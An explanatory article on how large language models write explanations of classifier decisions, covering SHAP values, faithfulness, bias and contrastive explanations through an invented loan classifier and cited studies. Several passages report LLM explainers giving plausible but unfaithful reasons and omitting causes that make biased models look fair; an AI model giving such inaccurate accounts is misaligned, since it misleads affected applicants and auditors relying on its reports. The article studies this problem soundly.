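# Explanations of classifier decisions written by large language models, and the biases they carry

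## What a written explanation of a classifier's decision is

A classifier is a computer program that gives each input one label from a fixed set. An email filter, for example, labels each message "spam" or "not spam". Lenders use classifiers to assess loan applications, and websites use them to detect hateful posts. A classifier's features are the pieces of information it uses from the input, such as whether an email contains the word "free" or how many months someone wants to take to repay a loan. The label the classifier gives is called the predicted label, whether or not it is correct, and the other labels in the set are called alternative labels.

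Most modern classifiers give no reasons for their decisions. A random forest, for example, combines the predictions of many automatically built decision trees, and nobody can work out a reason by reading hundreds of trees. Researchers have tried several ways of adding explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of explanations by human annotators and found three main kinds: highlighted words, structured explanations that follow a set form, and free text. A free-text explanation justifies the decision in ordinary prose, so people without training, such as loan applicants, can read it.

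A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can write an explanation of a classifier's decision. The user gives it a text, called the prompt, that describes the case and asks why the input got its label. The LLM that answers is the explainer. It may also be the classifier, since an LLM can also choose labels.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, give an example from a public dataset of German loan applications from the 1970s. A random forest rejected an applicant, and the LLM Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a letter explaining why. The letter gave the length of the loan as the most influential factor, at 48 months against an average of about 18 among approved applicants. It then cited the low balance in the applicant's checking account, and added that the credit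 history had counted in the applicant's favour.

### An invented loan classifier

A smaller case makes the parts easier to see. Take an invented classifier with three labels: "decline", "refer to a person" and "approve". It uses three features, computes a score for each label and gives the label with the highest score. For one invented applicant the features contribute these amounts:

| Feature | Decline | Refer to a person | Approve |
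| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan length | +2.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| One missed payment | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Income | 0.0 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

Loan length contributed most to the predicted label, "decline". The missed payment also contributed to it, and income had no effect on it. Why the classifier chose "decline" rather than "refer to a person" is a separate question, answered by subtracting one label's column from the other's.

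The entries in the table are SHAP values. Each one measures how far one feature pushed one prediction up or down, averaged over combinations of the other features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted the idea from cooperative game theory. The SHAP values for a prediction, added to a base value, equal the classifier's score. The base value is the score to expect before any feature is known. In the invented example every base value is zero, so the SHAP values alone add up to the scores.

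The averaging matters because a feature's effect can depend on what the classifier already has. Suppose that the score for "decline" is 1.5 when only the loan length is known, 0.5 when only the missed payment is known, and 3.0 when both are. Income never changes it. If loan length comes first, it adds 1.5. If it comes after the missed payment, it adds 2.5. The average is 2.0, the figure in the table. The missed payment adds 0.5 or 1.5, for an average of 1.0. For any number of features M, the general formula is:

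φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, S is a set of other features, f is the score when only the features in brackets are known, and the sum runs over every possible S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Most classifiers cannot run with a feature missing, so the method averages over values that the feature might have had. The number of sets also doubles with each added feature. Programs therefore usually approximate, often by assuming that the features vary independently, which may well be false for income and loan length. Even an exact SHAP value gives only a size and a direction. The figure +2.0 does not explain why a long loan should count against anybody. If a letter to the applicant adds that long loans leave more time for something to go wrong, the explainer supplied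 that reason.

### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "We declined your application because your income is too low to carry the repayments." Lenders often give explanations like this, and few applicants would question it. But it is false, because income contributed nothing to "decline" and was the only feature that favoured "approve". The applicant may spend months raising their income and then ask for the same long loan again.

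The sentence is plausible, meaning that readers find it convincing, and unfaithful, meaning that it does not report what moved the classifier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for distinguishing strictly between the two properties. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also point out that readers cannot detect unfaithfulness by reading the explanation, because anyone who already understood the classifier would not need it.

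Surveys of readers measure whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) showed members of the public explanations that GPT-4 had written from SHAP values. These readers found the explanations convincing in 93.2% of cases. Data scientists, who also saw the SHAP values, found them convincing in 77.8%. The gap may come from the data scientists' training or from having numbers to compare with the prose.

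Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation compresses what the classifier did and always loses something. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. "We declined your application because the loan was too long" omits the missed payment, which contributed a third of the score for "decline", but it is much closer to the truth than the sentence about income.

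LLMs probably learned this kind of omission from people, who seldom list every cause. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024), three raters read GPT-4's answers to 200 varied instructions. A majority of the raters found explanations in 137 answers. Of these, 79 listed contributing factors and 86 contained illustrative material such as examples. None argued for a wrong answer, but an illustration can be true and helpful without describing how the answer was reached. For example, someone who uses the paper's illustration of sharing out a pizza to explain that 12 divided by 4 is 3 probably didn't think of a pizza while doing the division.

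### Three arrangements

Researchers use the phrase "LLM explanations" for set-ups in which the explainer has very different information. For instance, *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) includes in a single scheme both LLMs that write out steps towards their own answers and LLMs that put another program's medical prediction into words for a doctor.

In a self-explanation, the LLM explains a label it chose itself. The computation that produced the label took place inside the explainer, so the LLM might have access to the real reasons that no outsider has. Old rule-based programs had such access. For example, the medical system MYCIN could display the rule it had executed, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but an LLM has no such rule to display. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) start from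 the observation that the reasons an LLM gives when prompted "may not bear any relationship to the computation" behind its decision. They fine-tuned the LLM Llama-3.1-8B, that is, trained it further on examples, to describe which inputs set off particular patterns of activity inside it. Its descriptions of patterns absent from the training examples scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, compared with 40 for the best result from prompting without training.

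On a harder test, which used whole internal states instead of single patterns, the trained model's descriptions correlated with its real activity at 0.50. A related model with almost nine times as many parameters reached at most 0.34 when trained to describe the same model. Llama-3-8B, a related model of the same size, reached 0.49, so some of what looks like privileged access comes from being built alike.

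Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt the case for introspection more broadly. In one kind of experiment, LLMs had predicted labels that researchers derived from the LLMs' own internal states. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well or better, so the task could be done without introspection. In another, LLMs had to detect tampering with their internal states, and four models often mistook an odd prompt for tampering. The best contrary evidence they discuss comes from Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned LLMs to give randomly chosen weights to the features in a classification problem. The LLMs then reported those weights accurately, under strong controls against guessing from the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions,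 but is neither universal nor reliable. An LLM that has not been trained or tested to explain its own decisions can therefore draw on the input, its own label, and perhaps some privileged access that a reader cannot count on.

An outside explanation concerns a label that another system chose. In the simplest form, the explainer receives only the input and the label. Martens and colleagues call the result an "LLMstory". For a refused loan, the explainer can draw on what it has learned about why lenders usually refuse, but it has no information about this lender's classifier. If one classifier relies on income and another on loan length, and both decline the same applicant, the explainer receives the same prompt for each and cannot tell which reason applies. The explanation may still be right. *How good is my story? (2024)* mentions earlier evidence that LLMs can write faithful narratives without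 SHAP values, as one would expect when a classifier relies on the usual factors.

Such a guess can miss something that affected the decision. In the study by Martens and colleagues, an image classifier had labelled a picture of a lighthouse "missile". Given the label and a description of the picture, GPT-4 wrote that the tall shape against the sky could pass for a missile's silhouette. The researchers then blurred parts of the picture one at a time, and the label changed when they blurred a cloud. The shape may have mattered too, but GPT-4 had no way to check the effect of either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes the same point about LLMs that explain human choices. A system that learns the outcome first may write a convincing reason for it without tracking what led to the decision.

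An outside explainer can do better if it also receives evidence of how the classifier reached the label. This evidence may be SHAP values or a counterfactual, which is an altered input that shows whether the label changes, like the picture with the blurred cloud. Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024), in *LLMs for XAI*, print such a prompt for a program that predicts house prices. It lists each feature with its value, its SHAP value and the average value among houses. For example, one house has a second floor of 854 square feet, with a SHAP value of 12,757.83 and an average of 583. The LLM's task is to turn the list into a simple narrative, so it rewords someone else's analysis and never examines the pricing program.

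If the analysis is sound, such an explainer has evidence of which features mattered, how much and in which direction. *How good is my story?* makes explicit that a narrative that matches its SHAP table is faithful to the classifier only if the table is. The explainer still has no evidence for the links it adds between the facts. Given evidence that the cloud had mattered, GPT-4 suggested that the cloud looked like the trail of a launch, which the blurring could neither confirm nor rule out. The explainer can also get the facts themselves wrong. In a loan narrative that Martens and colleagues print as an example, GPT-4 writes that the applicant lives in their own house, although the application form lists the housing as rented.

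These arrangements came into use over less than a decade. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, paid crowdworkers to explain the labels in a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained networks on these explanations to produce both a label and a reason. In a small sample of cases where the label was correct, only 35% of the reasons were too. Having the network write the reason first raised that to 64% but lowered label accuracy by about two points. In 2021, few-shot prompting made most of the crowdworkers' labour unnecessary by replacing a large training set with a handful of worked examples. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, used 48 examples per task and got reasons from the LLM GPT-3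 that human judges rated 51% plausible on average, against 76% for human-written ones. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, gave GPT-3 the correct label and asked "why?". Researchers later began turning attribution scores, such as SHAP values, into prose. Burton and colleagues (2023), whose work Zytek and colleagues describe, had eight computer scientists write narratives for training two smaller language models. Later that year, Martens and colleagues produced such narratives with only a prompt to GPT-4.

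### Three places where bias can enter

Under discrimination law and ordinary fairness, a decision should not depend on protected attributes such as sex, race, age and health. A written explanation can go wrong about these attributes in three places.

The classifier may be biased. The invented loan classifier does not receive the applicant's sex, but it does receive income, so it can still put women at a disadvantage where they earn less than men. Income then acts as a proxy for sex. If the classifier relies on a proxy, a faithful explanation will reveal this and give the applicant something to contest. An explanation that focuses on a harmless feature will hide that reliance.

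The explainer's account of the classifier may be biased even when the classifier is not. An LLM has learned expectations about what makes a good borrower, and these can override the evidence in the prompt. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the typical result a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. In their German loan data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour. It sounds like a disadvantage, and GPT-4o-mini, a small LLM, described it as one every time. This kind of error can occur without any prejudice about people, but it most affects whichever group has the misdescribed feature most often. An explainer may also claim that the protected attribute itself affected the decision. If the classifier never received that attribute, the attribute has no SHAP value, so the claim can only have come from the LLM.

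Bias can also lie in how the explainer addresses different people, even when everything it says is true. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models (2026)* opens with an LLM-assisted system rejecting two job candidates with identical qualifications. One rejection recommends reconsidering the candidate once a particular gap is closed. The other reads, in full, "This candidate does not appear to meet the current requirements." Comparing the decisions would reveal no bias, since both are rejections, but only the first candidate learns what to do next. This also matters legally, because Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act provides for a "clear and meaningful explanation" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision about someone.

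When the classifier and the explainer are separate systems, a researcher can test each for bias separately. The researcher can first change the applicant's sex or its proxies and see whether the label changes, then keep the label and the SHAP values fixed, change only the sex in the explainer's prompt, and compare the explanations. In a self-explanation, one LLM produces both the label and the reasons, so the same change to the prompt can alter both at once.

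## Asking for a reason for the predicted label

The simplest way to get a free-text explanation is to give an LLM the input and the predicted label and ask why. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this with GPT-3 by writing a short document that breaks off where the explanation should begin. GPT-3 then continued it. One of their prompts asks whether a first sentence makes a second one true, and it has these parts:

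| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction | "Let's explain classification decisions." |
| Worked examples | 12 other sentence pairs, each with its label and an explanation |
| Input | "A dog carries an object in the snow." / "A dog is asleep in its dog house." |
| Possible labels | true, false, neither |
| Label | false |
| Request for a reason | "why?" |

GPT-3 continued, "A dog cannot carry something while asleep."

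This version of GPT-3 had no special training in following instructions, so the prompt relied mostly on worked examples to show it how long an explanation should be and what sort of reason to give. Each prompt held between 8 and 24 examples, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,049 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. For sentence pairs, the researchers included the same number of examples for each label.

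Prompts for conversational LLMs arrange the same parts as separate turns. In a prompt from *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), the user asks for the sentiment of a text, the LLM replies with a label, and the user then asks for an explanation. Because the reply is ordinary text, a developer could put another program's label in its place, and the LLM would receive that label in the same form as its own.

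"Why?" can mean "why is the label correct?" or "what made the classifier choose it?" The sentence about the sleeping dog answers the first question. So do the worked examples, which are about horses, trees and trucks and never describe a classifier. The two questions can have different answers. A loan applicant, for example, may be a poor risk for one reason and have been refused for another.

### What the explainer samples from

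An LLM writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on all the text so far, and a program picks one. Call the input x, the label y, and the instruction and worked examples c. The explanation e consists of the tokens e₁ to eₙ. Its probability is:

p(e | c, x, y) = p(e₁ | c, x, y) × p(e₂ | c, x, y, e₁) × … × p(eₙ | c, x, y, e₁, …, eₙ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt contains the refused applicant's form and the letter so far reads "We declined your application because your". The LLM might give "income" a probability of 0.5, "credit" 0.3 and "loan" 0.1. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it will write "income" every time, while sampling from these probabilities will write it about half the time.

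Income contributed nothing to "decline" in the invented loan classifier, but the formula can't reflect this because it has no term for the classifier's scores, its weights or anything else about how the classifier works. If we ask the LLM ten times and all ten letters give income as the reason, that shows only that the LLM strongly associates refusals like this one with income.

In a self-explanation, whatever made the LLM favour the label may also influence the reasons it gives. But once the label is in the prompt, the LLM assigns the same probabilities to possible explanations whether it chose that label or somebody typed it in.

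*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2021) looked for a link between label and explanation in versions of T5, a smaller language model, that produced both together. One test disturbs the input and checks whether the label and the explanation get worse together. The other checks whether the same parts of the input matter to both. The models did well on both tests. The researchers treat this association as necessary for a faithful explanation, but it isn't sufficient, since a label and an explanation can depend on the same word in different ways.

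### Before or after the label

When the explainer is also the classifier, it can give the label first or the explanation first. *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (2018) set out the label-first order as a formula, for programs that learn from experts' labels and explanations:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) × p(e | y, x)

The explanation-first order splits the same probability differently:

p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) × p(y | x, e)

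For a single fixed probability distribution, the two products are equal. An LLM given two different prompts may not behave like a single distribution, so the order can change both the label and the reasons.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish two things people might want from an explanation. One is that the label causally depends on the explanation, which is possible only if the explanation comes first. The other is that the explanation correctly describes how the model reached the label, which is also possible if it is written afterwards. They also found that LLMs tended to be more confident in their labels when they explained first, which makes sense because the LLM has already written an argument when it chooses the label.

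Early work gave mixed evidence on whether explanations are better when generated before or after the label. Camburu and colleagues got more correct explanations by putting the explanation first, but the labels were somewhat less accurate. *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* (2020) reports that explanations generated without a label were often irrelevant or even misleading, so for inputs with no known label, its method also used explanations from similar sentences. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, summarise a study by Huang and colleagues (2023) that swapped the order in prompts to ChatGPT about the sentiment of film reviews. The study also varied how ChatGPT was asked to mark the important words, and found no method clearly more faithful than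 the others.

An outside classifier chooses the label before the language model explains it. Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the label, always the correct one, because they had found in pilot studies that it was hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the label. Other researchers had avoided this problem by keeping only the cases the model got right, which may make explanations look better than they are.

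The researchers also removed the request for a reason and had GPT-3 pick the label itself. It was right on 46% of the sentence pairs and on 50.8% of questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday life. So about half of the explanations it had written were for labels it would not have chosen. Crowdworkers had rated the explanations' acceptability on a scale from −1 to 1. For CommonsenseQA, the average was 0.5 whether or not GPT-3 would have chosen the correct label. For sentence pairs, it was 0.1 where GPT-3 would have chosen wrongly and −0.1 where it would have chosen correctly.

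The explanations differed in some ways depending on whether GPT-3 would have chosen the label itself. On CommonsenseQA, for example, they supported the label better when it would have, scoring 0.7 against 0.3. But a reader who found an explanation acceptable could conclude almost nothing about whether GPT-3 would have given that label. Wiegreffe and colleagues advised against using these explanations in real applications until researchers understood this better.

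### GPT-3 against paid writers

That study mainly tested whether GPT-3 could replace the crowdworkers who had written earlier collections of explanations. It used e-SNLI for sentence pairs, and CoS-E and ECQA for CommonsenseQA. For 250 cases from each collection, three crowdworkers compared GPT-3's explanation with the human one and chose the better one or called it a tie.

The researchers ran the comparison twice. In the first run, the worked examples in the prompt contained explanations from the collections, some of them poor. GPT-3 copied their faults, including a recurring phrase in CoS-E about how "rivers flow trough valleys". For the second run, the researchers wrote new explanations for all 115 cases from which they drew worked examples. The table shows how often the crowdworkers preferred each side, with ties making up the rest.

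| Collection | GPT-3, original examples | Human text | GPT-3, rewritten examples | Human text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoS-E | 44.8% | 20.3% | 78.9% | 7.2% |
| ECQA | 34.4% | 52.7% | 45.7% | 44.5% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% | 63.6% | 40.7% | 49.6% |

Better examples helped on all three collections, although the crowdworkers often disagreed with one another. The comparison with ECQA may also be slightly unfair to the human writers, who explained both why the correct answer was right and why the others were wrong. The judges never saw the other answers, so part of each ECQA explanation may have seemed unnecessary to them.

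Crowdworkers also rated the explanations one by one. GPT-3's were nearly always grammatical and usually true, but they added little new information. On a scale from −1 to 1, they averaged 0.1 for new information, compared with 0.6 for the human explanations in ECQA and 0.2 for those in e-SNLI. For example, to explain why "empty" was the answer to a question about the state of a person's bladder immediately after peeing, GPT-3 wrote, "After peeing, the bladder is empty." GPT-3's explanations also supported the label less well than the human ones did, and for sentence pairs their average for support was slightly below zero.

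Raters did not seem to mind the lack of new information much. Their acceptance of an explanation correlated at 0.31 with its grammar and only 0.05 with whether it offered anything new. Still, all three raters accepted the explanation GPT-3 produced with greedy decoding in only 46.3% of CommonsenseQA cases and 31.5% of sentence pairs.

To do better, the researchers had GPT-3 write five explanations for each case, one by greedy decoding and four by sampling. The sampled ones were worse on average, but at least one of the five satisfied all three raters in 79.5% of CommonsenseQA cases and 51.2% of sentence pairs. To pick out the acceptable explanations, the researchers collected about 19,000 yes-or-no judgements for each task and trained a filter, itself a language model, to predict which ones people would accept.

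On CommonsenseQA test questions, the filter selected an explanation that all three raters accepted 59.9% of the time, compared with 52.0% when selecting the explanation to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability. For sentence pairs, the figures were 38.7% and 32.0%. The filter's selections also contained more new information and supported the label better. In a new comparison with ECQA, crowdworkers preferred the filtered GPT-3 explanations in 70.1% of cases and the human-written ones in 19.9%.

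The filter learned from the question, the correct label, the explanation and the raters' verdicts, none of which records how a classifier reached a decision. If a lender used such a filter on letters to refused applicants, the filter would favour letters that readers accept. In the invented loan case, it might well pass the false letter about income and might reject the true one about the length of the loan.

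### Newer explainers

Worked examples matter much less for LLMs trained to follow instructions. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, had four such LLMs write explanations for 840 pairs from e-SNLI and 750 health claims from the HealthFC dataset. Each LLM wrote them once with four human-written examples and once with none. On e-SNLI, the examples brought the wording slightly closer to that of the human explanations. For GPT-4o mini, a score for shared words rose from 0.333 to 0.366. On the health claims, the same score hardly changed.

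The researchers then added the explanations to the inputs of four small classifiers and measured the change in accuracy. On e-SNLI, explanations that GPT-4o mini wrote without examples raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, and those it wrote with examples raised it by 17. Human explanations raised it by about 29. On the health claims, the LLMs' explanations helped more than the human ones. The researchers had told the LLMs not to reveal the label, but the gain in accuracy still measures how much an explanation reveals about the correct answer.

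GPT-3's trouble with supporting the label has not gone away. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, measured how strongly an explanation supports or opposes the prediction that it accompanies, and found this consistency lacking in more than 62% of explanations. Their measure extends an older idea, the weight of evidence, which in its basic form is:

log [ p(e | x, y) / p(e | x, not y) ]

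Suppose a lender's explainer writes "We considered your full financial profile." If it is equally likely to write this after an approval or a refusal, the ratio is 1 and the weight is zero. The sentence may be true, but it supports neither label. If the explainer is ten times as likely to write a sentence after a refusal as after an approval, the ratio is 10 and the weight is positive. Even a large weight shows only that the explanation fits the label, and a false explanation can fit very well, as the sentence about income fits a refusal.

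Some evidence about self-explanations is more encouraging. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 LLMs with 500 million to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models within each family gave more faithful explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that an explanation helps an observer predict what the LLM will do with related inputs. Neither result applies to outside explanations, where the explainer and the classifier share only the input and the label.

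### Habits learned from people

Kunz and Kuhlmann trace the form of LLM explanations partly to human writing and partly to later training, which rewards some kinds of answer over others. Human explanations vary with the subject, and so did GPT-4's. It usually named contributing factors when it explained a fact or a list of suggestions, but seldom when it explained a mathematical answer, probably because a calculation can be set out in full. It explained its answer to only 11 of the 29 instructions that asked it to classify a text. Anyone who wants a reason for a label therefore usually has to ask for one, and the wording of the request matters.

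People who name only some causes usually pick the ones that seem most relevant. Someone who says that eating less beef helps the climate might mention methane from cattle, leave out deforestation, and never think of the electricity used by cattle fences. Kunz and Kuhlmann cite research showing that people favour causes that are recent, surprising, intentional or immoral. People also leave out whatever they expect the listener to know. "He wears shorts because he is in Malta" explains the shorts only to a listener who knows that Malta is warm.

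Mentioning only some of the causes saves a listener time, but an auditor needs to know what the classifier relies on. In the invented loan case, the length of the loan contributed twice as much to "decline" as the missed payment did. But the missed payment looks more like somebody's fault than the 48-month term does, so an explainer with human habits of selection might mention only the missed payment, and an applicant would find that natural. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that such an omission can make a biased model look fair.

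Illustrations, too, help an applicant more than an auditor. If a letter describes an invented borrower who falls behind in the fourth year of a loan, an auditor has to work out that this borrower played no part in the decision. Kunz and Kuhlmann still see some use for selective explanations in finding faults. A developer who reads many of them has reason to investigate if the same factor keeps turning up or an expected one never does.

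Brandl and Eberle asked four LLMs for the sentiment of film reviews and then, when the answer was correct, asked them to pick the words in the review that supported it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, three of the LLMs scored between 0.53 and 0.60 for agreement with human annotators on English reviews. The fourth, Mixtral, reached at most 0.35. The LLMs' choices agreed far less with scores computed by tracing each label back through the LLM's own network than with the annotators' choices, and that agreement was often close to zero.

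That could mean that the LLMs named the words a person would name, regardless of which words had influenced their predictions. But the scores are not a perfect standard. The highest-scoring words were often in the researchers' question, from which neither the people nor the LLMs could pick. And when the researchers masked the selected words, the LLM's confidence fell by about the same amount whether the words came from people, LLMs or the scores.

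A model that has only learned to sound human can still give a faithful explanation by luck. Siegel and colleagues point out that some problems have one natural solution, which a capable model and a person may both use. When they do, the human-sounding explanation also describes the model's own method correctly. This is least likely when the classifier used a factor that people would disapprove of, which is when an audit matters most.

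### Comparing the cited words with a simple classifier

An explanation of why a text got its label usually mentions some of the text's words, and a researcher can check whether those words help predict the label. Patil (2025) did this in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*. The LLM DeepSeek-R1 labelled 25,000 film reviews from IMDB (96.5% correctly), 7,458 news items from AG News (84.7%) and 70,000 short descriptions from WikiOntology (96.9%), and explained each label. The WikiOntology labels are categories such as "album" or "company".

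Patil then trained two simple classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, on the same tasks. These classifiers add up a contribution from each word or two-word phrase in the text, so anyone can see which ones supported or opposed a label. A word's contribution is its learned weight for the label multiplied by a measure of how prominent the word is in that text. For each text, Patil took the five strongest supporting and five strongest opposing words and counted how many of each appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. If an explanation mentioned two of the five supporting words, its coverage was 40%.

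The average coverage, with logistic regression as the reference, was:

| Dataset | Supporting words, correct label | Supporting words, wrong label | Opposing words, correct label | Opposing words, wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiOntology | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| AG News | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| IMDB | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more supporting words and fewer opposing ones. The pattern also held for the support vector machine, and when Patil counted the top three or seven words instead of the top five. It was weakest for film reviews, perhaps because reviewers can express an opinion in many ways.

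The explanations are about DeepSeek-R1's decisions, not the simple classifier's. Patil says that the comparison measures overlap with an outside standard, not faithfulness to DeepSeek-R1. An explainer given only the text and the label could score well by naming words that anyone would connect with the label. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek-R1 did not make up its reasons afterwards, although Patil leans towards that reading.

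Patil tested whether the words mattered to DeepSeek-R1 as well by removing some of them from the AG News texts and having it label the texts again. Its accuracy was 84.75% without the top supporting words and 85.37% without randomly chosen words. The small difference suggests DeepSeek-R1 usually didn't need the words that its explanations cited so often. Removing the opposing words raised accuracy to 87.68%, so those words seem to have misled it.

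DeepSeek-R1's explanations of wrong labels may contain more opposing words partly because of how the words were scored. Patil describes scoring each word for or against the label that the simple classifier predicted, which could differ from DeepSeek-R1's. Suppose a review praises the "superb" acting in a film that the reviewer disliked. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels the review positive and cites "superb", while the simple classifier correctly labels it negative. "Superb" then counts as an opposing word, although it supports DeepSeek-R1's label. Cases like this may account for some of the extra opposing words, without any change in how DeepSeek-R1 explains itself.

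## Asking why another label was not chosen

People who ask "why?" about a decision often expected a different one. A refused loan applicant who had hoped for approval wants to know why the classifier chose "decline" rather than "approve". Another may only have expected a member of staff to look at the form, and wants to know why the classifier chose "decline" rather than "refer to a person". These questions can have different answers, and an answer to either is a contrastive explanation. Philosophers call the outcome that did not happen the foil, which for a classifier is an alternative label.

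### What separates two outcomes

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton defends the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. Most events have too many causes to list, so Lipton proposes a rule for choosing among them. As Miller (2018) states it in a paper also called *Contrastive Explanation*, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening.

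Lipton's later essay *Making a Difference* imagines that Johnson wins a race at high altitude. Johnson and Williams both do well at altitude, but Christie doesn't. The altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why Johnson won rather than Williams.

Other philosophers read the question differently. Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" asks only why P happened and Q did not, so we could answer by explaining P and adding that P ruled out Q. Lipton objects that any explanation of Johnson's win would then serve just as well for every loser. Lewis proposed citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, Lewis visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a visit to Oxford, but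 it would no longer explain the choice. Lipton's rule would exclude the Monash invitation because the Oxford invitation corresponds to it.

Miller applies the rule to an image classifier that labels a picture "crow". An ordinary explanation might list the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Someone who asks why the label was not "magpie" already knows that the picture shows a bird, and magpies have beaks and feathers too. A better answer would mention the white colouring that magpies have and this bird lacks.

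A contrastive explanation can leave out every cause that the two outcomes share, so it is usually shorter. But the explainer has to know which alternative the questioner has in mind, and people often don't mention it. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) suggests asking them, or inferring the alternative from what would normally have happened. Treating "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?" doesn't shorten the answer, since a full answer to that question still needs all the causes of P, as Lipton showed. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom the survey also discusses, doubt that every "why?" has an unstated alternative, since people sometimes ask out of plain curiosity.

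A classifier's fixed set of labels makes it easier to guess which alternative a person has in mind. In an invented dialogue from the survey, a person asks why a program that identifies insects and spiders did not label a picture "octopus". The program replies that it classifies only arthropods. Comparing features would not have been a good answer, because "octopus" was not a possible label.

### Subtracting one label's scores from another's

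When a classifier gives every label a score, we can find what separates two labels by subtraction. In the invented loan classifier, loan length contributed 2.0 to "decline" and 1.8 to "refer to a person", a difference of only 0.2. The full results are:

| Feature | Decline minus refer | Decline minus approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loan length | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| One missed payment | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| Income | −0.4 | −1.0 |
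| Total | +1.0 | +3.5 |

The main reason for a decision depends on which other label it is compared with. Loan length contributed most to "decline", but it raised the score for referral almost as much, so it hardly helps to explain why the form was not referred to a person. The missed payment is the main reason for that. Loan length is the main reason the application was declined rather than approved. "We declined your application because the loan was too long" is therefore a good answer for an applicant who hoped for approval, but it would mislead someone who expected a referral.

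This subtraction is exact for SHAP values. Each SHAP value is a weighted sum of changes in a score, and the weights are the same for every label. The difference between two labels' SHAP values is therefore the SHAP value for the gap between their scores:

φᵢ(decline) − φᵢ(refer) = φᵢ(decline − refer)

If the base values are not zero, we have to subtract those as well. Suppose a classifier gives "decline" a much higher score than "refer to a person" for the average applicant. "Decline" then starts with the higher score before we count any feature of this application. A complete answer would have to include the fact that this classifier rarely refers anyone.

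Income has a negative difference in both columns, so it favoured each alternative over "decline". Lipton leaves open what an explanation should include when several differences have opposing effects. This doesn't complicate the arithmetic, but a person or an LLM writing a letter has to decide whether to mention a feature that counted in the applicant's favour.

When a classifier has only two labels, asking why it didn't choose one is the same as asking why it chose the other. The two probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. If loan length contributes +0.3 to "decline", it contributes −0.3 to "approve", and subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6. The subtraction doubles every other feature's contribution to "decline" too, so the order of the features stays the same. Experiments with two labels, such as positive and negative film reviews,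 therefore can't show whether an explainer adapts its reasons to the alternative.

An outside explainer that receives only the application and the labels has no scores to subtract, so its account of how the classifier distinguishes "decline" from "refer to a person" can only be a guess.

### Evidence, missing facts and edits

An explainer could answer "why didn't you refer my application to a person?" in several ways:

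- It could give a difference in the evidence: "Your missed payment counted towards refusal and slightly against referral."
- It could name a fact that the alternative lacks: "Your file contains no letter from an employer."
- It could describe an edit that would change the label: "Without the missed payment, we would have referred your application."

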